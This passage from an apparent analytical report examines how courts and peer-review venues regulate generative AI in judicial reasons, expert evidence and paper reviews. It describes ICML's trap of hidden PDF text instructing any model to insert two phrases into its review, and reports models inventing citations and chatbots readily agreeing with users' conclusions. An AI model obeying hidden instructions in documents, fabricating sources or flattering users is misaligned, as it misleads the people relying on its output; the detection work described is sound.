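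None of these high-risk duties applies to judicial systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The Act as first adopted set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities.

### The case for and against writing up a finished decision

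Quebec's chief justices describe judging as a human act of deliberation and moral responsibility that a program cannot perform even in part. On that view, explaining a decision is part of judging, so a judge who has decided the result must still explain it herself. This view faces the objection about clerks' drafts that Giammalva Bonfigli raised. The chief justices distinguish a model from a clerk because the model lacks understanding and accountability and its workings are opaque.

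Their checklist offers a more practical argument about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one reads first. It covers whether the judge worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using generated text as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. A judge who starts from a model's grounds may never discover that her own were inadequate, as she might have by writing them out herself.

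Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, describes a case in which the Quebec Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's award because AI had helped to write the reasons. The court objected to invented references and to the rigidity of programmed logic, which it thought incompatible with discretion. Checking the citations can catch invented references. The objection about rigidity fits older rule-based programs better than language models, whose output varies with small changes in the instruction.

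Lebovits takes the opposite view: "A judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment." He thinks a judge has the same duty to verify a model's draft as a clerk's or an intern's, and crosses the line when AI replaces her independent evaluation of the record and the law. The Canadian preamble partly supports him, because it forbids delegating a decision to either a clerk or a computer program. But its examples of proper help from a clerk are legal queries, and it does not mention drafting a judgment.

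Speed is the other main argument for permissive rules. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted that AI would deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost. A litigant who has waited two years for a ruling may reasonably prefer a checked machine draft to another six-month wait. But Quebec's guidelines warn that full verification can cancel out the apparent gain, and Felsky and Eltis note that human verification may become unachievable as models evolve. If so, judges will find it harder to do the checking that the permissive rules depend on.

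Both sides accept that the judge must supply the decision, but they disagree about how much else she must supply before the model starts writing. Two of Schlegel's own sample instructions differ on this point. One asks for a ruling "for the following reasons", which the judge fills in. Another tells the model that a passage is too conclusory and that it should expand the factual basis. In the dismissal case, the judge might fill in that three named emails would let a jury infer age bias, and the model would only have to put this into prose. If she wrote only that the evidence raises a real dispute and then asked for a fuller factual basis, the model would choose which emails to rely on.

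A rule could therefore allow a model to express grounds that the judge has specified but bar it from finding new ones. Brazil's requirement that the text follow the judge's instructions comes close to this, though a single line could count as "instructions". Such a rule would be harder to apply than Quebec's ban, because a judge may switch between the two kinds of request within a minute. Quebec's ban is simpler to state but no easier to enforce, since, as Lebovits points out, a skilled user can remove the usual signs of machine text and detection software is unreliable. A ban may thus mainly restrain judges who would have used the tool carefully. Brazil's resolution requires courts' systems to log automatically when generative AI helps to draft a judicial act, whereas Quebec's optional checklist leaves any record to the judge.

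## When an expert report is the expert's own opinion

The other side's lawyers can question expert witnesses under oath about what they read, who helped them and why they chose a particular word. A judge who has a model write up her reasons, by contrast, will rarely have to explain how she did it, because courts protect her deliberations. Courts have therefore learned much more about how people use language models from disputes over expert reports.

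### Why courts admit opinions

Witnesses normally tell a court what they saw, heard or did, and the judge or jury draws the conclusions. A neighbour may testify that a car was swerving, but not that its brakes were badly designed. Experts may give opinions because a judge or jury cannot assess matters such as brake design unaided. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

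The exception makes sense only if the opinion is the expert's own. A judge who cannot check the engineering relies on the engineer's qualifications, which give no reason to trust the opinion if the engineer is repeating someone else's conclusion. Courts therefore ask whether the expert reached the view independently of whoever is paying, whether the report gives the facts and reasoning behind it, and whether the expert can defend it under questioning.

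The classic English statement of these duties comes from a 1993 case about the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that ran aground and burned. The insurers refused to pay, alleging that the owners had arranged the loss. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had lengthened the trial by misunderstanding their role, and he listed the duties an expert owes the court. The evidence should be the expert's independent product, "uninfluenced as to form or content by the exigencies of litigation". Experts should mention facts that count against their opinion, say when a question falls outside their field, and never act as advocates.

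Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which governs expert evidence in the civil courts of England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them. In the report, the expert must list the literature they relied on and summarise their instructions. The expert must also state who carried out any test or measurement, that person's qualifications, and whether the expert supervised the work.

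### Reports that lawyers wrote

In US federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a report "prepared and signed by the witness". The committee that wrote those words in 1993 explained in a note that lawyers may help with the report, and that some experts, such as car mechanics, might need that help. The report must still reflect the testimony the witness will give. A mechanic who tells a lawyer why a brake line failed, then reads and signs the lawyer's accurate account, has prepared the report in the committee's sense.

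In *Manning v. Crockett* (1999), a federal court in Illinois said that lawyers may not make up an opinion "from whole cloth" and then ask an expert to adopt it. The next year, a federal court in Michigan rejected an expert's report in litigation against the insurer Jackson National because it closely resembled a report that a different expert had signed in another case with help from the same lawyers. In *Numatics v. Balluff* (2014), another Michigan court excluded an expert in a patent dispute after finding that the lawyers had written his report.

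The resemblance in the Jackson National case was good evidence because two people working separately are unlikely to choose the same sentences. Such a resemblance would be weaker evidence now, since experts who have never met may get similar paragraphs from the same chatbot.

English judges have had the same worry. In *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), the family of a child who had suffered brain damage at birth blamed the obstetrician's use of forceps. Two professors wrote a joint report for the family, and the family's barrister then revised it. Lord Denning thought the result read more like advocacy than an impartial report, and Cresswell later took his language from Lord Wilberforce's remarks on the point in the House of Lords. In *Andrews v Kronospan* (2022), the High Court withdrew the claimants' permission to rely on their expert because their solicitors had commented extensively on a draft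 statement that the two sides' experts were supposed to settle between themselves.

These courts cared about who supplied the substance and allowed a good deal of help with the prose. It is now harder for US lawyers to prove that the help went too far, because since 2010 the federal rules have protected draft reports and most communications between experts and the lawyers who hire them. The exceptions cover the expert's pay and any facts and assumptions that came from the lawyer. No rule gives an expert's exchanges with a chatbot the same clear protection, so an expert who uses one may face more questions than an expert who uses a junior lawyer.

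### Invented sources

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to block it. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration, a written statement under penalty of perjury, from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock told the court that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn his notes into prose. He had typed "cite" in the notes as a reminder to add references, and the model had apparently treated it as an instruction.

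The state's lawyers apologised and asked to file a corrected declaration. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused and excluded Hancock's testimony. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* notes that she objected to his swearing to citations he had not checked, and did not fault him for using AI in his research. She also reminded the lawyers of their own duty under Rule 11, and suggested that they might now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they verified the output. Brewster's *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* calls this a significant shift, because courts have usually let lawyers rely on an expert's opinion without much checking. The court still denied the motion to block the law.

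Hancock had very probably formed the opinion himself, since he had studied the subject for years and was working from his own notes. He plainly breached the duty of personal certification. Provinzino made a broader criticism, accusing lawyers and experts of giving up their independent judgment for ready-made answers. As with Judge Richeri's ruling in Esquel, the evidence of careless checking was much stronger than the evidence that a program had produced the reasoning.

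A smaller error brought a smaller penalty in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case. One of Anthropic's lawyers had the company's own model, Claude, format a reference in an expert's declaration. Claude gave a real article a false title and false authors, although the link was correct. In May 2025 the court struck the one paragraph that relied on the article and said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. Claude was only formatting a reference, but it produced the same kind of falsehood that models can produce when drafting.

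The fabrications in *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care* concerned the central issue. A whistleblower sued in Utah under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money. He alleged that anaesthetists had used their phones during operations billed to Medicare. A representative of the agency that runs Medicare testified that phone use does not affect payment, which badly weakened his claim. The whistleblower then offered an expert on government standards.

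Padis (2025), in *Competent Testifying Expert Supervision Is Required in the Age of AI*, describes that expert's report, which contained invented testimony from the agency and quoted a "Nevada Medicare Provider Manual" that does not exist. At his deposition the expert first denied using AI and then admitted it, and he had not kept his prompts or the AI's answers. Another report for the same side had already cited his. The defendants asked the court to exclude him, award costs and disqualify the whistleblower and his lawyers. But the case ended on 30 September 2025, before the court ruled on those requests, and neither side objected to the dismissal, according to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*.

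*LeDoux v. Outliers*, in the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, involved both ghostwritten expert reports and invented sources. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the plaintiff as a nurse who says the Army court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. Her lawyer filed at least five documents containing dozens of inaccurate citations, and some of the expert reports had them too. The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare those reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools she said she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations either.

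In July 2026 the court fined the lawyer who had used the tools $3,000. On 18 August it excluded an expert whose report the lawyer had offered to oppose the defendants' motion for summary judgment. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* reports that the judge found the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702. Without the expert, the nurse did not have enough evidence for a trial, so the judge dismissed her claims with prejudice, meaning she cannot bring them again.

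The *LeDoux* court could perhaps have excluded the report under the older ghostwriting cases, by asking how much of it the expert had written. It did not need to, because false citations are far easier to prove. But checking for false citations would not catch an expert who signed, unread, an entire report that a lawyer had written using better software and with perfect references.

Mosby (2026), of the Expert Witness Institute in Britain, warns in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* that experts should not count on spotting errors "by eye" in their own subject. In the Hancock case, a specialist did overlook false references to work in his own field.

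### When a model writes up the expert's opinion

Suppose an orthopaedic surgeon examines a patient, reads the hospital notes and spends fifteen minutes dictating her opinion that a colleague damaged a nerve during a knee operation, giving three reasons. A model turns the dictation into ten pages, which she corrects and signs. If courts allow a lawyer to write up a mechanic's opinion, using a model this way seems no worse. The risk of slanted text might even be lower, since one side pays the lawyer.

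The difficulty is the extra length. Fifteen minutes of speech is perhaps two thousand words, and ten pages may hold twice that. Some of the extra text is medical background, but some may be argument. The draft might add a claim that a competent surgeon would have ordered a nerve test within 48 hours, which she never said. If she considers the claim, finds that it matches her own practice and can say why, she may fairly adopt it, as a judge may adopt a better ground that a clerk suggests. If she leaves it in because it sounds right, she will have trouble explaining the 48-hour limit to a barrister.

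Questioning works well against this kind of addition, but many civil cases settle after the sides have exchanged reports, so an expert may never have to defend a sentence that a model wrote.

The order of work also matters for independence. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston manufacturer, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued the company and 3M, which they accused of failing to service the site's gas detectors properly. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that 3M's expert used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report, and that his prompts became public. He had asked for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and, in another prompt, told the program to show that 3M was "0% at fault". According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026), the plaintiffs claimed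 that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report.

That percentage is the opposing side's estimate and, like the forensic count of words in the Yukos arbitration, it concerns who composed the text. The prompts are more damaging. An expert who starts from the conclusion his client wants and asks for arguments to support it is acting as an advocate, even if he types every word himself, and Cresswell said experts must never do that. The prompts do not quite prove that he started from the conclusion, because he might have finished his analysis before opening ChatGPT. But an expert with his own reasons would normally tell the program what they were.

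### The prompts in the Shell case

In 2021 the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell and other operators of a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, alleging that they had failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert to address what Shell knew about those risks and when. The evidence was in a very large set of documents that the defendants had handed over.

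Oreskes worked with Alexander Kaurov, a computational scientist, who processed the documents on a Microsoft cloud server that the foundation says it rented only for this case. He used OpenAI models to find documents that might be relevant to particular questions. Oreskes discussed the searches with him, then read every document the models had selected. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" and that AI had generated nothing in her report.

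The defendants wanted the prompts, but the foundation answered that there were none because the team had used only search terms, which it had already disclosed. *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), by the legal research company Minerva26, explains why this answer is technically weak. A search engine looks for the words a user types, whereas a language model interprets an instruction, for example to read a document, decide whether it discusses sea-level rise and return the document's number. The phrase "sea-level rise" is only one part of that instruction. In his own sworn declaration, Kaurov referred to "prompts" and said that he had used them interactively and had not kept a complete log.

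On 18 May 2026, magistrate judge Thomas Farrish, who handles pretrial matters, ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. His short order rejected three objections, and Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* reproduces most of it.

1. The foundation said that prompts fell outside the scope of discovery, the pretrial exchange of information. Farrish held that an expert's method is open to discovery, and that the way Oreskes's team had narrowed down the documents was part of her method.
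2. The two sides had agreed not to seek each other's expert notes, drafts and communications, and the foundation argued that prompts were notes. Farrish answered that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it blocks relevant evidence, and this one did not mention AI.
3. The foundation said it had nothing more to produce. A court normally accepts such a statement, but Kaurov's use of the word "prompts" gave the defendants a solid reason to doubt it.

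Farrish ordered the foundation to search diligently for records and either disclose what it found or state in a signed response that there was nothing. The foundation could be sanctioned if that statement was untrue. Farrish did not find that any records had survived. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* points out that the order covers prompts and queries but not everything the model produced in reply.

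The foundation objected on the day the response was due, and on 3 June District Judge Vernon Oliver stayed the order while he reviewed it. According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), the foundation argued that Farrish had applied the broad standard for ordinary discovery instead of the narrower one for experts, and that the one precedent he cited was not about experts. The foundation also argued that the defendants had asked for the prompts only informally, so no court could compel an answer. Minerva26 thought this procedural argument was the most likely to succeed. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) quotes the defendants' reply that AI deserves no "special, unwritten discovery rules".

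On 20 November 2026, Oliver rejected every objection and affirmed the order. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added a second ground. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to contain the basis for each opinion, and he held that the prompts a team uses to choose which documents the expert reads are part of that basis. The foundation must comply by 18 December 2026.

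Oliver's reasoning goes further than Farrish's. If prompts are part of the basis of an expert's opinion, and not just part of a discoverable method, the expert must disclose them with the report instead of waiting for someone to ask, and so must save them from the first session. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge in Connecticut, and the facts helped the defendants, since the prompts had determined what a historian read. Neither ruling covers a lawyer's own prompts, or an expert who uses a model only to polish her prose.

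Mayer Brown objects that the order could expose every preliminary step of an expert's research, including false starts that never influenced the opinion. That is a fair worry when an expert uses a model to brainstorm, but less so when the model filters material, because removing material influences the opinion. US courts have also long allowed parties to examine the search terms, sampling rules and training decisions behind computer-assisted document review.

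### When a model chooses what the expert reads

Oreskes read each document the model had selected, so the quotations in her report should be real and in context. This is the part of her work that a judge can most easily check. She could not read the documents the model left out, and she has no complete record of the instructions that excluded them. The judge with the 300-page dismissal file has the same problem when a tool lists the emails that suggest age bias.

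How much it matters that a model filtered the documents depends on what the expert claims. Suppose a historian writes that a company's engineers warned of flooding at a terminal in 1995. A single authentic memo proves it, and a poor filter can only have hidden further support, or perhaps a later memo withdrawing the warning. If she writes instead that no manager discussed flooding before 2005, her opinion depends on the filter catching every relevant document. A model prompted to look for "sea-level rise" might miss an engineer's note on the height of a storm wall. Claims about what a company usually said depend on the filter in the same way, and so does a doctor's statement that the medical literature supports a view when a model chose the articles.

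An expert can estimate what a filter missed by reading a random sample of the rejected documents. If none of 600 sampled documents is relevant, the true share among the rejected documents is probably below 0.5 percent (dividing three by the sample size gives a rough limit at 95 percent confidence). Among 100,000 rejected documents, there could still be up to 500 relevant ones. This is a good reason to phrase the claim that "no manager discussed flooding" cautiously, but hardly a reason to reject the method, since a human assistant would miss documents too and few experts measure how many.

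An expert who keeps a record of the prompts and a sample of the rejected documents could therefore defend a machine's choice of documents about as well as she could defend an assistant's, but without them she can defend only the documents she read.

### When a model runs the calculation

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute in a New York court over the management of a family trust. An expert for the side challenging the trustee calculated the damages and cross-checked his figure with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. On the witness stand he could not recall what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used or how it worked. The court then asked Copilot a similar question three times, about how much $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to, and got three different answers between about $948,000 and $951,000.

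The court found the expert's calculation unreliable, partly because he had used AI but also because he had left out fund fees and taxes. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that before admitting such evidence a court should hold a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the technology.

The answers in the court's experiment differed by about 0.3 percent, which would seldom change the result of a case, and a test of a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about current models. A stronger objection is that the expert could not show his working. If he had provided a starting sum, a list of annual returns and a formula, the opponent's accountant could have redone the calculation in minutes and argued about the inputs.

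A trial judge in Delaware excluded an expert for a related reason in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025). The expert had valued eight patents partly with a commercial tool that gives each patent an impact score, and he could not explain how it calculated the scores. The tool had also apparently listed the wrong owner for the patents in dispute. He understood the formula in a second tool, but he gave all its inputs equal weight, including the number of inventors named on a patent, without saying why.

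If courts literally required experts to explain their tools, they would exclude a lot of ordinary evidence. Few radiologists could explain the software that turns a scanner's signals into an image, and courts accept their opinions because other people have tested the scanners against known cases. An expert can reasonably rely on a tool she could not build if there is good published evidence of its error rate on the kind of task she uses it for. Nobody in *Weber* offered such evidence for Copilot.

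How a model does a calculation matters more than whether a model was used. If a model answers a question about investment returns directly, it may generate the number as text, and nobody can retrace the steps. If it instead writes a spreadsheet or short program to do the arithmetic, the expert can read the formulas, rerun them and hand them over. The model has then done roughly what a research assistant does, and someone must still be able to justify the choice of formula and inputs.

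Experts can most easily defend using AI to check a report they have already written. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who wrote his report from decades of experience and only then asked a model to confirm his findings. The court was right that the opinion was his. The model's confirmation probably added little support, since chatbots readily agree with conclusions that users put to them.

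### What the rules ask of experts

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has the strictest rule. Under a practice note in force since February 2025, experts need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. If the court agrees, the expert must identify the parts that relied on it, name the program and version, and keep records that include the prompts. The rule does not cover programs that only correct spelling or transcribe speech.

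This rule clearly covers the surgeon's dictated opinion, which is probably the least troubling of these uses. It less clearly covers a filter like Kaurov's, because choosing which documents to read is not obviously preparing a report's content. The permission requirement at least lets the two sides dispute the tool before the expert has spent a year relying on it, whereas the Connecticut court ruled more than a year after Oreskes had served her report.

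Victoria's Supreme Court took a lighter approach in its 2024 guidelines for litigants. They allowed AI help with witness evidence but urged particular caution, and asked each witness to make sure that the final document reflected their own knowledge and words. Asking for the witness's own words is stricter than the American committee note, which lets an expert such as a mechanic sign a report worded by a lawyer.

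In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed in a 2026 consultation that experts explain any use of AI in their reports beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. An existing rule similarly requires a report to identify who carried out each test and that person's qualifications, but it was written for human helpers.

US rules are patchier. Padis notes that the federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use in briefs but has no equivalent rule for expert reports. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida vouches that the legal authorities in it exist, but this rule does not clearly cover an invented medical article. The *Weber* court's disclosure requirement comes from a single trial-level judge.

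In August 2025, a federal advisory committee also published for comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output, such as an AI estimate of a car's speed from video footage, without an expert to present it. The court could admit the output only if it met the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for human experts. Under the usual timetable for federal rules, the proposal could not take effect before December 2027.

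Rule 707 would not apply to Hancock, Oreskes or the damages expert in *Weber*, because a human expert put forward the evidence in each case. Its purpose is to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by leaving the expert out. If a party instead hires a qualified person to sign a machine's analysis, Rule 702 and the requirement that the witness prepare the report still apply. Courts can enforce both well when the expert has kept the prompts or admits under questioning that he cannot explain a figure. They have had much less success with experts such as the one in *Khoury*, who kept no record and at first denied using the tool.

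## Peer review: confidentiality, the reviewer's own judgment and enforcement

Peer reviewers can't be questioned under oath, which is how lawyers exposed careless expert witnesses. Most reviewers are unpaid, and an editor who doubts a report will usually look for another reviewer instead of asking how the first one wrote it. Journals and conferences have therefore relied on written rules, and lately on technical traps. Many of the rules fail to separate two objections that need different remedies. The first is that a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a chatbot breaches confidentiality. The second is that the journal offered its authors an assessment by a fellow researcher, not by a machine.

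### What a private tool solves

Authors submit unpublished ideas that a rival could use. In its *Peer-review Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires reviewers to keep all information about submissions confidential. ICML also tells them not to share a submission with anyone without approval from the programme chairs, who run the selection. Entering a submission into an outside company's chatbot plausibly counts as sharing it. The company may store the text, and on some accounts it may train later models on it.

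A reviewer can avoid most of the confidentiality risk by choosing a different tool. A model that runs on her own computer doesn't send the manuscript anywhere, and business subscriptions usually bar the supplier from training on customers' text. For its 2026 conference, ICML called both kinds "privacy-compliant", along with consumer accounts that have opted out of training, but admitted that this was an oversimplification. ICML also asked authors for their consent, because some object even to private tools.

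None of this addresses the second objection. Suppose a reviewer uses a model on an offline laptop to assess a manuscript she has not opened, then files the result as her own. She has leaked nothing, and the report may be accurate, but no researcher has assessed the paper. Another reviewer reads the paper, decides that the main proof fails, and pastes one paragraph into a free chatbot to ask what a term means. He has breached confidentiality, though the judgment is his own.

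In its 2026 rules, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required reviewers to disclose any use of a model. It also warned that a reviewer who had a model write a whole review risked two separate violations, one for any false statements in it and one for breach of confidentiality. A reviewer who submitted an accurate review written by a private model, such as one running on a laptop, and disclosed this would apparently have broken none of these rules. The rules made reviewers responsible for accuracy and confidentiality but did not expressly require them to assess the paper themselves.

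### What funders, journals and conferences allow

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, objects to AI in peer review on grounds of both confidentiality and the reviewer's own judgment. In June 2023 it barred reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique, and it treated uploading an application to an online tool as a breach of confidentiality. A group of British funders, including Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation, adopted similar bans on both practices that September. The US National Science Foundation took a narrower line in December 2023, when it barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved, a wording that allows uploads to approved tools.

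In 2023 Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, told reviewers not to upload a manuscript to AI tools, or even their own report for a language edit. It added that the technology could not do the critical thinking a review needs. That reason depends on what models can do, so it may stop being true.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of computer science conferences and a few general journals over the 2025 and 2026 review cycles. (Computer science conferences review full papers, and publishing at a leading one counts for as much as publishing in a journal.) Some, such as the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV, ban language models. Nature, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) allow help with grammar and clarity. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning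 conference, has also let reviewers use a model to understand background concepts, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles language-technology papers, permits tools that help check proofs. A few venues, including ICLR, list no forbidden tasks and rely on disclosure and accountability.

Even specialists read these texts differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) includes ICLR 2026 among the venues that allow reviewers to use LLMs only for polishing.

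| Rules | Where the manuscript may go | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (2023) | Not into online AI tools | Nothing in the analysis or the critique |
| US National Science Foundation (2023) | Approved AI tools only | Not settled by the upload ban |
| Nature (2026) | Not into "unsecured or public AI tools" | Language edits |
| ACM conferences (2026) | Not into any language model | Language edits |
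| ICML 2026, Policy A | Not into any language model | Nothing |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Private tools, if the authors allow it | Explain the paper, find related work, polish text |
| ICLR 2026 | Only where confidentiality is kept | No listed limits, but reviewers must disclose use |

The ACM and Nature rows differ only on confidentiality. ICML's two policies differ on both points, and the conference ran them side by side.

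### ICML's two policies

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report an even split in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Of the 74 who answered the final version of the survey, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred limited use. About 40 percent also said that losing help with writing would hamper them so much that they might stop reviewing.

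ICML's Policy A prohibited language models at every stage, apart from incidental use in web search or spelling checkers. Under Policy B a reviewer could give the submission to a private tool, ask it to explain concepts, look for related work and have it polish her text. She could not ask it to summarize the paper, judge its quality, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or an outline, or write the review. Quebec's chief justices, by contrast, allow their judges to ask for a summary if it is strictly descriptive. The recommended procedure resembles Judge Schlegel's. The reviewer reads the paper, sets the program aside while she writes down her summary, her overall judgment and her three main reasons, and returns to it only for polishing.

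Authors said whether they required Policy A or would accept either, and reviewers said which they preferred. Authors required A for 29.4 percent of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2 percent preferred A, 33.9 percent preferred B and half accepted either. The organisers gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers and did not assign A to anyone who strongly preferred B. Reviewers whose own paper required A had to be willing to follow it. About 63 percent of reviewers were placed under the ban.

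To catch violations, the organisers hid text in the PDF of each submission instructing any model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. Human readers could not see the text. The software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. A person checked every review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

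*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the trap flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had used one in more than half of their reports. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, without further review. Those papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, the authors whom each submission must nominate to review other papers. The first version of the announcement gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506. The organisers corrected it on 26 March and said that the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers of any active submission.

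The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. This is the chance across all of the roughly 53,000 reviews, so it is far stricter than an error rate of one in 10,000 per review.

A match proves that a model processed the PDF and that some of its output reached the review, but not that the reviewer skipped the paper. The organisers expressly made no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews. The Esquel chamber drew a much larger inference from a similar trace in Judge Richeri's ruling, but ICML didn't need to, because Policy A made any use of a model a violation. The trap also flagged about 2.9 percent of reviews under Policy B, and the organisers took no action on those.

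### How many reviewers broke the rules, and whether it mattered

After the conference, Kim and colleagues sent reviewers and organisers an anonymous survey. Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using a language model anyway. The survey excluded people the conference had already caught. If these respondents resemble the rest, the trap caught fewer than one in five violators. This estimate is rough because only a small share of reviewers answered, and those with awards for good reviewing were overrepresented.

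Compliance was no better under Policy B, where 36.5 percent of the 425 respondents reported at least one expressly prohibited use, such as brainstorming criticisms (24.2 percent) or identifying strengths and weaknesses (14.8 percent). The policy did not mention using a model to check technical correctness, which 40.7 percent had done. It is hard to say whether this counts as a prohibited use. If a model's output identifies a gap in a proof, that is a criticism, but a reviewer who then works through the step herself has a better basis for her opinion than one who never noticed the gap. Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses blamed heavy workloads and unclear boundaries, and one said a model had influenced them to change their final judgment.

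Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend decisions, had no specific rules. Of the 160 who answered, 75 had used a model in that work, often to combine the reviewers' views.

ICML also ran a randomised experiment. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10 percent (1,686 papers) to Policy A and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed under B. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the first group and 26.5 percent of the second. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers' stated confidence was also nearly identical. Reviews under B were about 7 percent longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved that gap.

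A second randomisation assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to A and 912 to B. On the same 940 papers, the B reviews were again slightly longer than the A reviews, and the scores and quality ratings did not differ.

This is good evidence that allowing limited use did not inflate scores or make reviews visibly worse, but weaker evidence about what happens when a reviewer uses a model, because so many reviewers ignored their assignment. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector, which classed as human-written 48.2 percent of those from reviewers randomly assigned to A and 35.4 percent of those from reviewers assigned to B. If that gap of about 13 points measures how far the policy changed behaviour, the results are still consistent with a shift of around half a point in the scores of the reviewers it affected. The survey answers suggest a much wider gap in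 use, and so a much smaller possible shift. The two groups could also have given the same average scores while favouring different papers.

### The estimate that a fifth of ICLR's reviews were machine-written

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine them. In November 2025 authors began posting reviews they suspected were AI-written. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, describes a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in a chatbot's output without removing its opening remarks.

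On 18 November Bradley Emi, of the company that makes Pangram, published *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), an analysis of all the reviews. Emi used a new classifier that sorts texts into five grades, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran the same classifier on ICLR reviews from 2022. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited.

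The control shows that the classifier rarely labels unaided human writing as AI-written, but it doesn't cover reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished, because there were hardly any in 2022. To test that case, Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier, had models polish them or write new ones for the same papers, and ran the results through five detectors. Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it labelled 3.1 percent of the polished reviews as AI-written. GPTZero, a competitor, labelled 3.4 percent of them that way.

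Saha and colleagues therefore doubt the 21 percent figure, though their own error rate cannot explain most of it. Even if every review written by a person had also been polished, an error rate of 3.1 percent would account for at most about 2,400 of the 15,899. A more serious problem is that a reviewer may read the paper, note five criticisms and have a model expand them into two pages. A detector may well classify the result as fully machine-written, although the assessment is hers. The estimate is therefore decent evidence of who wrote the sentences but poorer evidence of who judged the papers, much like the linguist's percentages in the Yukos case.

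Emi argues that AI often supplied the judgment as well as the text, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. This assumes the reviewers were otherwise alike, but those who rely on AI may be less experienced or more lenient to begin with. ICML found no difference in scores when it assigned policies at random.

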